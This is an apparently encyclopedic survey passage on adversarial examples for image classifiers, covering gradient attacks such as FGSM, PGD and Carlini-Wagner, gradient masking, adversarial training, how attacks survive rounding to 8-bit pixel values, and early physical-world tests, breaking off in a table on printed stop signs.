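# Adversarial images that survive rounding and random preprocessing, and how hidden gradients are found and overcome

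## How gradient attacks on image classifiers work

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The change can be too small for a person to notice when comparing the two pictures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites early examples from 2004 work on linear spam filters. It dates the discovery for neural networks to 2013, when Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with colleagues, independently showed that an attacker can compute the change by following a gradient.

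The gradient gives the direction and rate at which the model's error changes as each pixel value changes. It lets an attacker compute adversarial images with little computation, but the resulting pixel values are real numbers. The image must still fool the model after a program stores those values as whole numbers, and often after cropping, compression, a camera or deliberate random changes alter it further. Defenders have also published many models that have adversarial examples but whose gradients are no use to an attacker, and these models can look far more robust than they are.

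### From file to prediction

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. In the common 8-bit format, every value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and one step on this scale is called a grey level.

A program decodes the file into these numbers and prepares them for the network. The documentation for PyTorch's *resnet50*, a widely used classifier, lists typical steps. The program resizes the image to 256 pixels (232 for a newer set of weights), crops it to the central 224-by-224 square, and rescales the values to real numbers between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a fixed mean from each colour and divides by a fixed standard deviation. For example, a red value of 130 becomes 130/255 = 0.5098, and then (0.5098 − 0.485)/0.229 = 0.108.

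The network therefore receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 real numbers. Its layers turn them into one score per class, called a logit. Finally, the softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive probabilities that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and car become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts dog.

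Training needs a measure of error, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the picture does show a dog, the loss here is −log 0.67, or about 0.4. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes the gradient in both cases.

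### What the attacker may do

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack is harder because the model has to return the label the attacker chose beforehand.

Either task would be trivial without a limit on the change. An attacker who may move every value by more than half the range can turn any picture into uniform grey. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and most often measure it in the l-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 on the scale from 0 to 1 is eight grey levels, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may move that far at once. The l2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can use much of the budget on a few pixels.

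The usual budgets, adopted by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, are 8/255 in l-infinity or 0.5 in l2 for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. For CIFAR-10, the l-infinity budget allows a larger overall change than the l2 budget. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by eight grey levels gives an l2 distance of 1.74. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows only about 2.3 grey levels per value. Neither norm matches human perception well. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use both and decline to say which is better.

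Attacks are also limited by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and any defence around it. If the defence makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows how the program makes them but not their outcomes. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the model's outputs, or compute an adversarial example on a substitute model and hope that it also fools the target. White-box access is a strong assumption for a real attacker, but NIST explains that studying it tests a system against the worst case.

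### Three algorithms

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show why tiny changes to an image can matter. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign, and n is the number of inputs. With 150,528 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of one grey level (1/255), the sum rises by 5.9. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the same attack to work.

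Their fast gradient sign method takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function keeps only the direction for each value, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method made one network misclassify 89.4% of the images with ε = 0.25. That budget is large, but the digits stay readable because they are nearly black and white. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the best-known demonstration, in which a network classified an image of a panda as a gibbon after a change with ε = .007. This is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after that network's conversion to real numbers.

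One long step is crude, since the gradient changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, took many steps of one grey level instead and clipped the image back into the budget after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the same procedure from a random point within the budget. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

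xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

The step size is α, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget or the valid pixel range to the nearest permitted value. The program recomputes the gradient at the current image xₜ for each step.

This example uses three pixel values on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The attack has already taken some steps, and its current values are not whole numbers because it began at a random point.

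| Original value | Current value | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 127.3 | +0.020 | 129.3 | 128 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.400 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 250 | 251.2 | +0.001 | 253.2 | 253.2 |

The value that began at 120 stops at 128, the limit set by its budget. The value that began at 3 cannot fall below 0, the minimum for any pixel. The last value moves the full two levels, although its gradient is 400 times smaller than its neighbour's, because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

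PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss inside it. The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen target label. The requirement that the label change is awkward for an optimiser, so they replace it with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

f(x′) = max(Zₘ − Zₜ, −κ)

The first term is the size of the change in whichever norm the attacker chose (the l2 version squares it). In the penalty f, Zₜ is the logit of the target class and Zₘ is the largest logit among the other classes. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above and cat as the target, f is 2 − 1 = 1. It reaches zero when cat's logit equals dog's. If κ is 0, the penalty then stays at zero and the remaining optimisation steps only shrink δ. A larger κ requires a more confident mistake.

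The constant c weights the penalty relative to the distance. If c is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the distance has too little influence on the result, so the attack uses binary search to find a small c that still changes the label. To keep pixels in range without clipping, the l2 version optimises an unconstrained variable w and sets x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the best produced changes about a third the size of those from the worst, the cross-entropy loss commonly used in earlier attacks.

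### Two assumptions

All of these attacks usually treat pixel values as real numbers. An 8-bit file stores only whole numbers, so the 253.2 in the table has to be rounded. Rounding weakens an attack when the whole perturbation is only about one grey level.

Gradient attacks also assume that the network receives exactly the image that the attacker computed. Kurakin and colleagues observed in 2016 that all earlier work on attacking neural networks had assumed that the attacker could feed data directly into the model. Photographing the image breaks that assumption, but so does ordinary preprocessing. The ResNet-50 pipeline above resizes and crops the image before the network receives it, so an attacker who optimises the 224 by 224 input still has to make a file that fools the network after those steps. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises the average loss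 over many randomly sampled transformations of the image.

### What a failed attack means

If PGD fails to change the label under a new defence, the budget may contain no adversarial examples, or it may contain many that the gradient did not lead to, which is called gradient masking. The attack's output looks the same in both cases. Defensive distillation, an early defence that retrains a network on its own softened outputs, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image they tried.

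Scaling the logits can produce the effect on its own, as Croce and Hein showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight for the correct class is p − 1, where p is that class's probability, and the weight for each other class is that class's probability. For the dog picture, the weights are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves every image's predicted label unchanged, so every adversarial example still works. But the computer now stores the probability of dog as exactly 1 and the others as 0, so all three weights become 0 and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in nearly this state, and dividing its logits by a constant made PGD effective again.

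Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly for every permitted perturbation. Croce and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers instead run an attack and count the images that it fails to break. This count gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images. One CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.8%. Certified methods prove a lower bound, but it is often very loose.

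Evaluators now usually start with AutoAttack, in which Croce and Hein combined two PGD variants with automatic step sizes, a third gradient attack that minimises the size of the change, and a black-box attack that needs no gradient. They ran it on more than 50 published models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Even so, RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, have random components or run an optimisation loop at test time, because no standard evaluation is reliable for them. Each of these defences needs an attack designed specifically for it, called an adaptive attack.

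Adversarial training is the standard defence that has held up. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues framed it as two nested problems. The inner problem finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem adjusts the weights to lower that worst-case loss. Goodfellow and colleagues had already used single-step examples to cut their MNIST network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with larger budgets, training on single-step examples gives no protection against PGD, and they trained on PGD examples instead. The method has improved steadily, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered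 images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however large the models become. They estimate about the same ceiling for people, because at this budget some attacks alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

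## Whole-number pixel values, 2014 to 2024

Saving an adversarial image as a file rounds its pixel values to whole numbers, so 253.2 becomes 253. If the attack depended on the lost fractions, the classifier returns the correct label again, and the image is of little use to an attacker who has to upload a file. In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) take the problem's name from Carlini and Wagner and point to GitHub users who asked why their adversarial examples stopped working after being saved.

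Rounding can make anywhere from none to nearly all of an attack's adversarial images fail. The share depends on how much the attack changes each pixel value and how far it moves the image past the decision boundary, where the label changes. Early attacks mostly made large changes, so few of their images failed after rounding. Later attacks found much smaller changes, which rounding often erased.

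### Early treatments

Goodfellow and colleagues began their explanation of adversarial examples with the 8-bit image format, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. They argued that it is therefore not rational for a classifier to treat two inputs differently when every pixel value differs by less than that. Classifiers do so anyway because they add up many tiny differences. The format also limits attackers, because a change too small to record is lost when the image is saved, however strongly the network would have reacted to it.

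The basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues produces only whole-number pixel values, because the original values, the steps and the limits are all whole numbers. Every intermediate image can therefore be saved to a file without rounding. Each step changes a pixel by one grey level, and for a budget of ε grey levels the number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of eight and 20 for a budget of sixteen. Restricting the attack to whole numbers did little to protect the classifier, Inception v3. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, even the single-step method roughly halved its accuracy at the smallest budget they tried, two grey levels.

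An optimiser that searches for the smallest change has no such natural step. Carlini and Wagner solved the problem in real numbers, then rounded each value to the nearest whole number, which they wrote slightly degrades the result. When they needed to restore the attack, they ran a greedy search over the grid of whole-number images, changing one pixel value at a time. This search never failed. They judged success only on the whole-number image. They explained that others had largely ignored the issue because rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.1, about 25 grey levels, but their own changes were far smaller.

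In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results, the average untargeted l2 attack on Inception v3 had a length of 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the image's 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, that is 0.16 of a grey level per value, which rounding to the nearest level would erase completely. A whole-number perturbation of the same length can change at most about 6,700 values, or 2.5% of the image, by one level each. Carlini and Wagner also reported that they could obtain any desired label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. Their averages suggest that this holds for the easier cases. The largest change to any value averaged 0.004, or one grey level, for untargeted attacks, but 0.01, or about two and a half levels, for the hardest targets.

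### Success before and after conversion

By 2019 there were dozens of attacks, but few of their inventors had followed Carlini and Wagner in checking the image after its pixel values were converted to whole numbers. Bu and colleagues analysed 35 attacks on paper. Only the basic iterative method works in whole numbers throughout. Five others account for the rounding problem in some way. The other 29 do not, and 23 of them have no setting that would directly avoid it.

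They then ran 20 published tools with their default settings and measured success before and after converting the real-valued output to whole numbers. Fourteen tools lost some of their successes, and eight of those lost more than half. The ImageNet tests used 100 pictures from 100 classes, and the attacks were targeted wherever the tool allowed it.

| Attack | How it finds the change | Success before conversion | Success after |
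|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Whole-number gradient steps | 100% | 100% |
| Fast gradient sign (on MNIST) | One large gradient step | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| GenAttack | Genetic algorithm | 100% | 91% |
| L-BFGS | Optimiser balancing distance and loss | 100% | 77% |
| NES-PGD | PGD with a gradient estimated from queries | 100% | 53% |
| Decision-based attack | Moves towards the original image while keeping the wrong label | 100% | 28% |
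| DeepFool | Steps to the boundary of a linear approximation | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini–Wagner, l2 | Optimiser balancing distance and loss | 100% | 10% |

The attacks at the bottom of the table are designed to keep the change as small as possible. They stop almost as soon as the label flips, so a slight disturbance can flip it back. The whole-number attack loses nothing in the conversion because its pixel values are already whole numbers. The fast gradient sign method used a budget of 0.3, or 76.5 grey levels, so rounding off half a level makes almost no difference. When Bu and colleagues set that method's budget to exactly 76/255, the small loss from rounding disappeared.

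Bu and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner tool without the greedy search, so their 10% for the attack is not directly comparable with the result in the original paper, where the attack never failed after conversion. They later obtained a version with the search from Carlini and ran it with the settings he recommended for MNIST. Far more images then survived conversion, and the changes were no larger. Carlini and Wagner had also set the confidence margin κ to 0, which leaves the image at the boundary. Raising the margin helped in the tests by Bu and colleagues but required a larger change or more computation.

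Default settings can also make a safe attack fail. Foolbox, another collection of attacks, adds a binary search by default. After an attack succeeds, it searches the straight line between the original and adversarial images for the image closest to the original that still fools the network. If the attack changed a pixel value from 120 to 123, the value three tenths of the way along that line is 120.9, which is not a whole number. The basic iterative method lost none of its successes with this option off and 90% with it on. The table therefore measures particular programs with particular settings. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the tools attacked different networks and data sets, and that comparing them may be unfair.

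Changing the settings improved only three of the 13 affected tools other than the fast gradient sign method. The changes tested were raising the margin, switching off automatic changes of step size, and allowing larger perturbations overall.

They proposed an attack that uses only whole-number pixel values and needs only the classifier's class probabilities. The program draws random whole-number perturbations within the budget and ranks them by how close each comes to fooling the classifier. It then takes one of the best, narrows the range of some of its values away from those of the poor candidates, and samples again. In one example, the program searched within 20 grey levels of a flamingo photograph, and by the 388th round the classifier labelled the altered image a hook. The attack succeeded on close to 100% of images, which shows that whole-number adversarial examples can be found without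 a gradient.

### Why rounding erases small changes

In *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) use a short calculation to explain why large perturbations survive rounding and small ones are lost. They had surveyed 25 papers on adversarial images from two computer-vision conferences in 2019 and found that 88% produced arrays of real numbers rather than images. Of the three exceptions, two concerned physical objects or screens. Bonnet and colleagues think it is a mistake to assume that attackers can submit such arrays. A white-box attacker can feed any numbers to a private copy of the network, but wants to fool the same classifier running elsewhere, where it accepts only files. They add that the simplest defence against most of these attacks would be to check whether the input consists of whole numbers.

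Suppose that an attack perturbs n values and that the perturbation has Euclidean length ρ, measured in grey levels. Rounding adds an error between −½ and ½ to each value. If the errors fall evenly over that interval and have no relation to the perturbation, each has an average square of 1/12. The expected squared length after rounding is then

E(D²) = ρ² + n/12

According to this formula, rounding always makes the perturbation longer. The formula is accurate when the typical change is half a grey level or more, but it fails below that because the rounding errors then depend on the perturbation. For example, a change of +0.2 rounds to 0, so its error is −0.2.

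Suppose a perturbation has an average squared change of 0.04, or a typical change of 0.2 grey levels. By the formula, rounding should roughly triple the average square, to 0.04 + 0.083 = 0.123. But if the perturbation points in a random direction, the individual changes follow a bell curve, and only about 1.2% of them exceed half a level. Rounding turns these into changes of 1 and the rest into 0, so the average square actually falls by 70%, to about 0.012. For images of 299 by 299 pixels, according to Bonnet and colleagues, rounding shortens the perturbation only when its average square is below 0.08, or a typical change of about 0.28 grey levels.

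The direction of the rounding errors matters as well as their length. Above the crossover, the errors act increasingly like random noise, which has little effect on a network. Well below it, each error undoes the change to its own pixel, so together they point directly against the attack. The fast gradient sign method is the extreme case because all its changes are the same size. At ε = 0.4 grey levels, rounding restores the original image exactly. At ε = 0.6, rounding increases every change to a full level, two thirds more than intended.

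### Choosing floor or ceiling for each value

Rounding to the nearest whole number minimises the rounding error but does not account for the classifier. Bonnet and colleagues instead round each value up or down according to the effect on the attack. With n values there are almost 2ⁿ possible images, too many to try, but a linear approximation lets them choose the direction for each value separately.

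Let u be the change that the attack made to one value, and q the rounding error still to be chosen, so that u + q is either ⌊u⌋, the whole number below u, or ⌈u⌉, the whole number above it. Let g be the gradient, at the unrounded adversarial image, of the probability of the true class minus the probability of the wrong class that the attack was heading for. The attacker wants this difference below zero. For each value, the method minimises

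(u + q)² + λ · g · q

The first term is the squared distance from the original value, and the second estimates how the rounding error affects the classifier. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term. Going up instead of down adds 2⌈u⌉ − 1 to the squared distance and λg to the second term, so the rule is to round up if

1 − 2⌈u⌉ ≥ λg

and to round down otherwise. If λ is 0, every change moves towards zero, which gives the smallest distance but may restore the original picture. If λ is very large, only the sign of the gradient matters.

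Here is the rule at work on three values.

| Original value | Change u | Gradient g | Nearest whole number | λ at which the choice switches | Result at λ = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.3 | −0.004 | 120 | 250 | 121 |
| 64 | −0.4 | +0.002 | 64 | 500 | 63 |
| 200 | +1.6 | −0.004 | 202 | 750 | 201 |

In the first row, a higher value helps the attack, and moving from 120 to 121 adds only 1 to the squared distance. Once λ reaches 250, the benefit outweighs the added distance. The third value has the same gradient, but moving from 201 to 202 raises its squared distance from 1 to 4, so it needs a λ three times as large. At λ = 600, the three squared changes add up to 3, compared with 4 for nearest rounding. The estimated effect on the probability difference is also better for the attacker, at −0.0016 compared with +0.0004.

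For about a quarter of the values in a real image, one choice is better on both counts, so λ has no influence. The program computes the switching point of each remaining value and sorts these points. A binary search then finds the smallest λ at which the network misclassifies the whole-number image. Bonnet and colleagues run the actual network at each stage of this search and use the linear approximation only to rank the values, because it is often poor for ordinary networks. The procedure needs one gradient and, on ImageNet, at most 18 further runs of the network.

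The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks: an ordinary ResNet-18, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an l2 version of PGD. The adversarially trained network classifies 69.1% of the unaltered images correctly, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The distances below are the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in grey levels.

On the ordinary networks, nearest rounding made the iterative attacks fail, while the new rule almost fully preserved them. In four example pictures attacked with l2 PGD on ResNet-50, the changes measured 0.23 to 0.33 after nearest rounding, and the network again recognised the street sign, the baseball, the zebra and the school bus. With the new rule, the changes measured 0.32 to 0.51, still too small to see, and the network misclassified all four. For the fast gradient sign method on ResNet-18, the rule outperformed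 the unrounded attack by about ten percentage points at a distance of 0.4. The rule uses a fresh gradient, so it partly acts as an additional attack step. A very large λ, which makes the rounding follow the gradient's sign everywhere, also produced adversarial images, but typically at a distance of 0.7.

Rounding also mattered on the adversarially trained network, even though that network required much larger changes. In the same four pictures, with changes of 7 to 12 grey levels, nearest rounding restored the correct label in three. The new rule kept all four misclassified with slightly smaller changes than nearest rounding. These pictures show that a large perturbation can be fragile if the attacker has trimmed it until it barely works. They don't show how often this happens, because Bonnet and colleagues chose them as some of the worst cases for visible distortion. To help the attack,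 the new rule had to round about 14% to 17% of all values to the more distant whole number, compared with 4% to 5% on the ordinary networks.

*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) extends the method by allowing more than two choices per value. With four choices, a change of +0.3 may become −1, 0, 1 or 2, so the conversion can do more to repair a weak attack. *Generating Adversarial Images in Quantized Domains* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2022) adds a limit on the largest change to any value and extends the method to JPEG. A JPEG encoder converts each small block of the picture into frequency coefficients, divides each by a fixed number and rounds the result, so the attacker has to choose whole-number coefficients instead of pixel values. The 2022 method chooses them with a similar trade-off, between keeping the rounding error small and producing the wrong label. Bonnet and colleagues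 report that it adds no extra distortion, and that the resulting files also challenge defences that rely on JPEG compression.

### Rounding during the attack

All these methods repair the image after the attack has finished. An attack can also round at each step, so that later steps can compensate for earlier rounding. The best-known example is DDN (decoupling direction and norm), an l2 attack from 2019. At each step it moves the image along the gradient and then rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. If the last image fooled the network, DDN makes that length a few per cent shorter, and otherwise a few per cent longer. It then rounds every value to the nearest whole number. According to *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019), most other attacks that convert their output to whole numbers at all do so only at the end, by truncating.

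Rounding at every step also has a weakness, because it undoes any step that moves a value by less than half a grey level. For example, if a value starts at 120 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of 0.4 grey levels never change it, because each step reaches 120.4 and is rounded back to 120.

| Step | Rounded inside the loop | Real-valued running total | Whole-number image from the total |
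|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.4 → 120 | 120.4 | 120 |
| 2 | 120.4 → 120 | 120.8 | 121 |
| 3 | 120.4 → 120 | 121.2 | 121 |
| 4 | 120.4 → 120 | 121.6 | 122 |

The value in the second column stays the same however many steps the attacker takes. Rounding has the opposite effect on a step of 0.6, enlarging it to a full level each time. On the scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.001 is only about a quarter of a grey level, so a sign-based attack that rounds at every step would stall completely. An l2 attack such as DDN takes larger steps for values with larger gradients, so only the values with small gradients stall.

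The two right-hand columns show the remedy. The program keeps an unrounded running total for each pixel value and gives the network a rounded copy. It computes the gradient at the rounded copy but adds the step to the unrounded total, so small steps accumulate until the total crosses the halfway point between two whole numbers. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation through it would give no direction. The program therefore treats rounding as the identity when computing the gradient. This method is called the straight-through estimator, and it is the simplest form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The total can hover around a halfway point and make the image alternate between two versions, so the program should test each rounded image and keep the best one.

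Zhang and colleagues keep rounding inside the loop but correct for its effect on the perturbation's length. Their attack first crosses the decision boundary quickly, then moves along it towards the original image. At each step where the image is misclassified, the attack searches for the scale at which the rounded image is the intended distance from the original. They report less distortion on ImageNet after 20 steps than DDN after 100.

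Bonnet and colleagues compared three versions of DDN. The original, which rounds to the nearest whole number at every step, did worst. Running DDN without rounding and applying their own rule at the end did better, and applying their rule inside the loop, set to hit DDN's scheduled length, did best. How the attack rounds therefore matters more than when it rounds, though frequent rounding helps once the rounding method is good. In their main comparison, where every attack could compute 100 gradients, the original DDN did worse on the ordinary ResNet-50 than even the basic iterative method followed by their rule. They gave DDN step lengths of 100 and 500 there. Over an image of 268,203 values, a step of length 100 averages 0.19 grey levels per value, small enough that nearest rounding removes most of it. Bonnet and colleagues did not test a running total.

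The gradient-directed approach reappeared in *DMS* ("do more steps"), by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024). After the attack finishes, DMS computes one more gradient and rounds each value up or down, whichever helps the attack. This is essentially the rule of Bonnet and colleagues with a very large λ. If the image still fails, a second stage estimates how much each value contributes to the network's output, then moves the most useful 20% up by one level and another 20% down by one level. The success rates below are for Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, as a share of the adversarial images that each attack had generated.

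| Attack | Nearest | Truncated | DMS, first stage only | DMS, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 24.59% | 82.00% | 96.32% | 97.59% |
| Basic iterative method | 86.19% | 90.87% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 96.07% | 96.07% | 100% | 100% |

Truncating preserves the Carlini–Wagner attack much better than nearest rounding does, although it is the cruder operation. This is probably because truncating always goes down. A change from 120 to 119.7 becomes 119 when truncated, but 120 when rounded. Truncating discards small upward changes but enlarges small downward ones to a full level, so about half of the perturbation survives in a stronger form, whereas nearest rounding discards both. The basic iterative method lost nothing in Bu and colleagues' tests but 14% in those of Zhu and colleagues, probably because of the step size. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the step of 0.01 that Zhu and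 colleagues list is 2.55 grey levels, so the method no longer stays on whole numbers.

DMS gives up control over the distance from the original image to achieve its high success rates. Bonnet and colleagues look for the smallest λ that works, while DMS moves every fractional value in the direction that helps the attack. As published, its second stage also keeps values within 0 to 255 but not within the attack's budget, so a value already at the budget's limit can end one level beyond it.

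### When rounding hardly matters

Many researchers evaluate defences at 8/255 without rounding. They have a reasonable case when the attack uses the full budget. If PGD has changed a pixel value by the maximum of eight levels, the result is already a whole number, so rounding doesn't change it. For other values, rounding adds an average squared error of about 0.08, compared with 64 for a change of eight levels, and the error has no particular direction.

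Rounding also cannot break an l-infinity budget that is a whole number of grey levels. With a budget of eight levels, a pixel value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. Because both limits are whole numbers, any value between them stays within the range whether the program rounds up, down or to the nearest whole number. The same holds for the limits 0 and 255. Rounding can break a budget that is not a whole number of levels. At ε = 0.03, or 7.65 levels, a value of 127.65 rounds to 128 and exceeds the budget, so the attacker should lower the budget to seven levels beforehand. Rounding can also break an l2 budget. For a CIFAR-10 picture and the usual limit of 0.5, rounding should lengthen the perturbation to about 0.504, according to the n/12 formula.

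The measurements mostly agree with this view. Zhu and colleagues found that only about 4% of PGD's adversarial images stopped working after rounding to the nearest whole number. They also computed images on one network and tested them on others, which requires perturbations that work with some margin. In those tests, DMS beat simpler rounding methods by only about one percentage point on average.

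But a large budget helps an attack survive rounding only if the attack uses it. NES-PGD works within a fixed budget, and Bu and colleagues still saw its success fall from 100% to 53%. It did better when they switched off its automatic step-size adjustment. The basic iterative method failed in Foolbox because a search trimmed a successful perturbation back to the boundary. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, three of the four example pictures reverted although their changes measured 7 to 12 grey levels. Rounding therefore matters for any attack that minimises distance, stops at the first success or trims its result, and for every attack with a budget of one or two grey levels. Running a few more steps after the label changes is a precaution that takes little computation, and testing the saved file shows whether that image still fools the model.

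A defender who ignores the whole-number constraint errs on the side of caution. Every whole-number image within the budget is also a real-valued one, so a proof that no real-valued adversarial example exists covers every file an attacker could save. But a real-valued adversarial example may not remain adversarial once its pixel values are converted to whole numbers. Bu and colleagues ran MIPVerify, which searches exhaustively for adversarial examples, on 100 MNIST digits. It found real-valued examples for 42% of them, and none remained adversarial after conversion. If the budget is below one grey level, no whole-number adversarial example can exist, because the only 8-bit image within the budget is the original.

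## Optimising over many transformations, 2016 to 2018

Testing the saved file shows whether an adversarial image survives rounding, but not whether it survives being photographed or cropped. By the middle of 2017, the evidence on that conflicted. Kurakin and colleagues had printed adversarial images and photographed them, and many still fooled the classifier. Luo, Boix and colleagues (*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, 2015) and Lu, Sibai and colleagues (*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, 2017) found that cropping the picture or moving the camera usually restored the correct label. The three groups tested different changes, and none had optimised an image to survive a range of changes.

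### Prints, crops and stop signs

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light. They did not fix the distance, but they pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. A program then found codes in the corners of each sheet, straightened the photograph and cut out the pictures. Inception v3 therefore received each picture close to its original position and size, with whatever blur, noise and colour shift the printer and camera had added.

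The destruction rate covers pictures that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it. It is the share of these that the classifier gets right again once the adversarial version has been transformed. The table gives results for a budget of 16 grey levels, with 102 randomly chosen pictures per attack. The last column instead uses pictures that the classifier had misclassified with at least 80% confidence before printing.

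| Attack | Accuracy on the adversarial files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, confident mistakes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

The attack that worked best on digital files worked worst once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that iterative attacks find subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. A wider confidence margin helps an image survive rounding, but here the images from iterative attacks that the classifier got wrong most confidently were the most fragile, perhaps because that confidence depends on exact relations between neighbouring pixels. In separate digital tests, changing brightness and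 contrast undid fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from the first two attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those from the iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues had not tried to make their images survive these changes, and they expected an attack that modelled the camera to do better.

Luo and colleagues worked only with digital images. They computed the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of a network's top five predictions, then ran the network on a crop of the perturbed image. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, the attack cut top-five accuracy from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping to the object restored it to 78.0%. Knowing the crop helped an attacker little if the defender then changed it. An attack computed on the cropped object cut accuracy to 1.8%, but shifting the crop slightly brought it back to 76.8%.

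Luo and colleagues explain the recovery by treating the network as roughly linear near the image. After a crop T, the score of the correct class is then about w·T(x) + w·T(δ), where w is the network's local weights, x the original image and δ the perturbation. The network was trained on objects at many sizes and positions, so the first term hardly changes. But training doesn't make it respond to a shifted or resized perturbation as it did to the original one, so the second term shrinks. Part of the recovery also comes from using the smallest perturbation that works, which leaves the image at the decision boundary. When Luo and colleagues instead fixed the perturbation's size at a barely visible level, cropping improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points, and an attacker could defeat the crop with a perturbation about five times as large.

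Lu and colleagues tested stop signs, with self-driving cars in mind. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as label them. They printed 100 unaltered signs and three adversarial versions of each on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The fast gradient sign method could change each pixel value by up to 51 grey levels, so the changes were plainly visible. The table shows the share of photographs in which YOLO found the stop sign.

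| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
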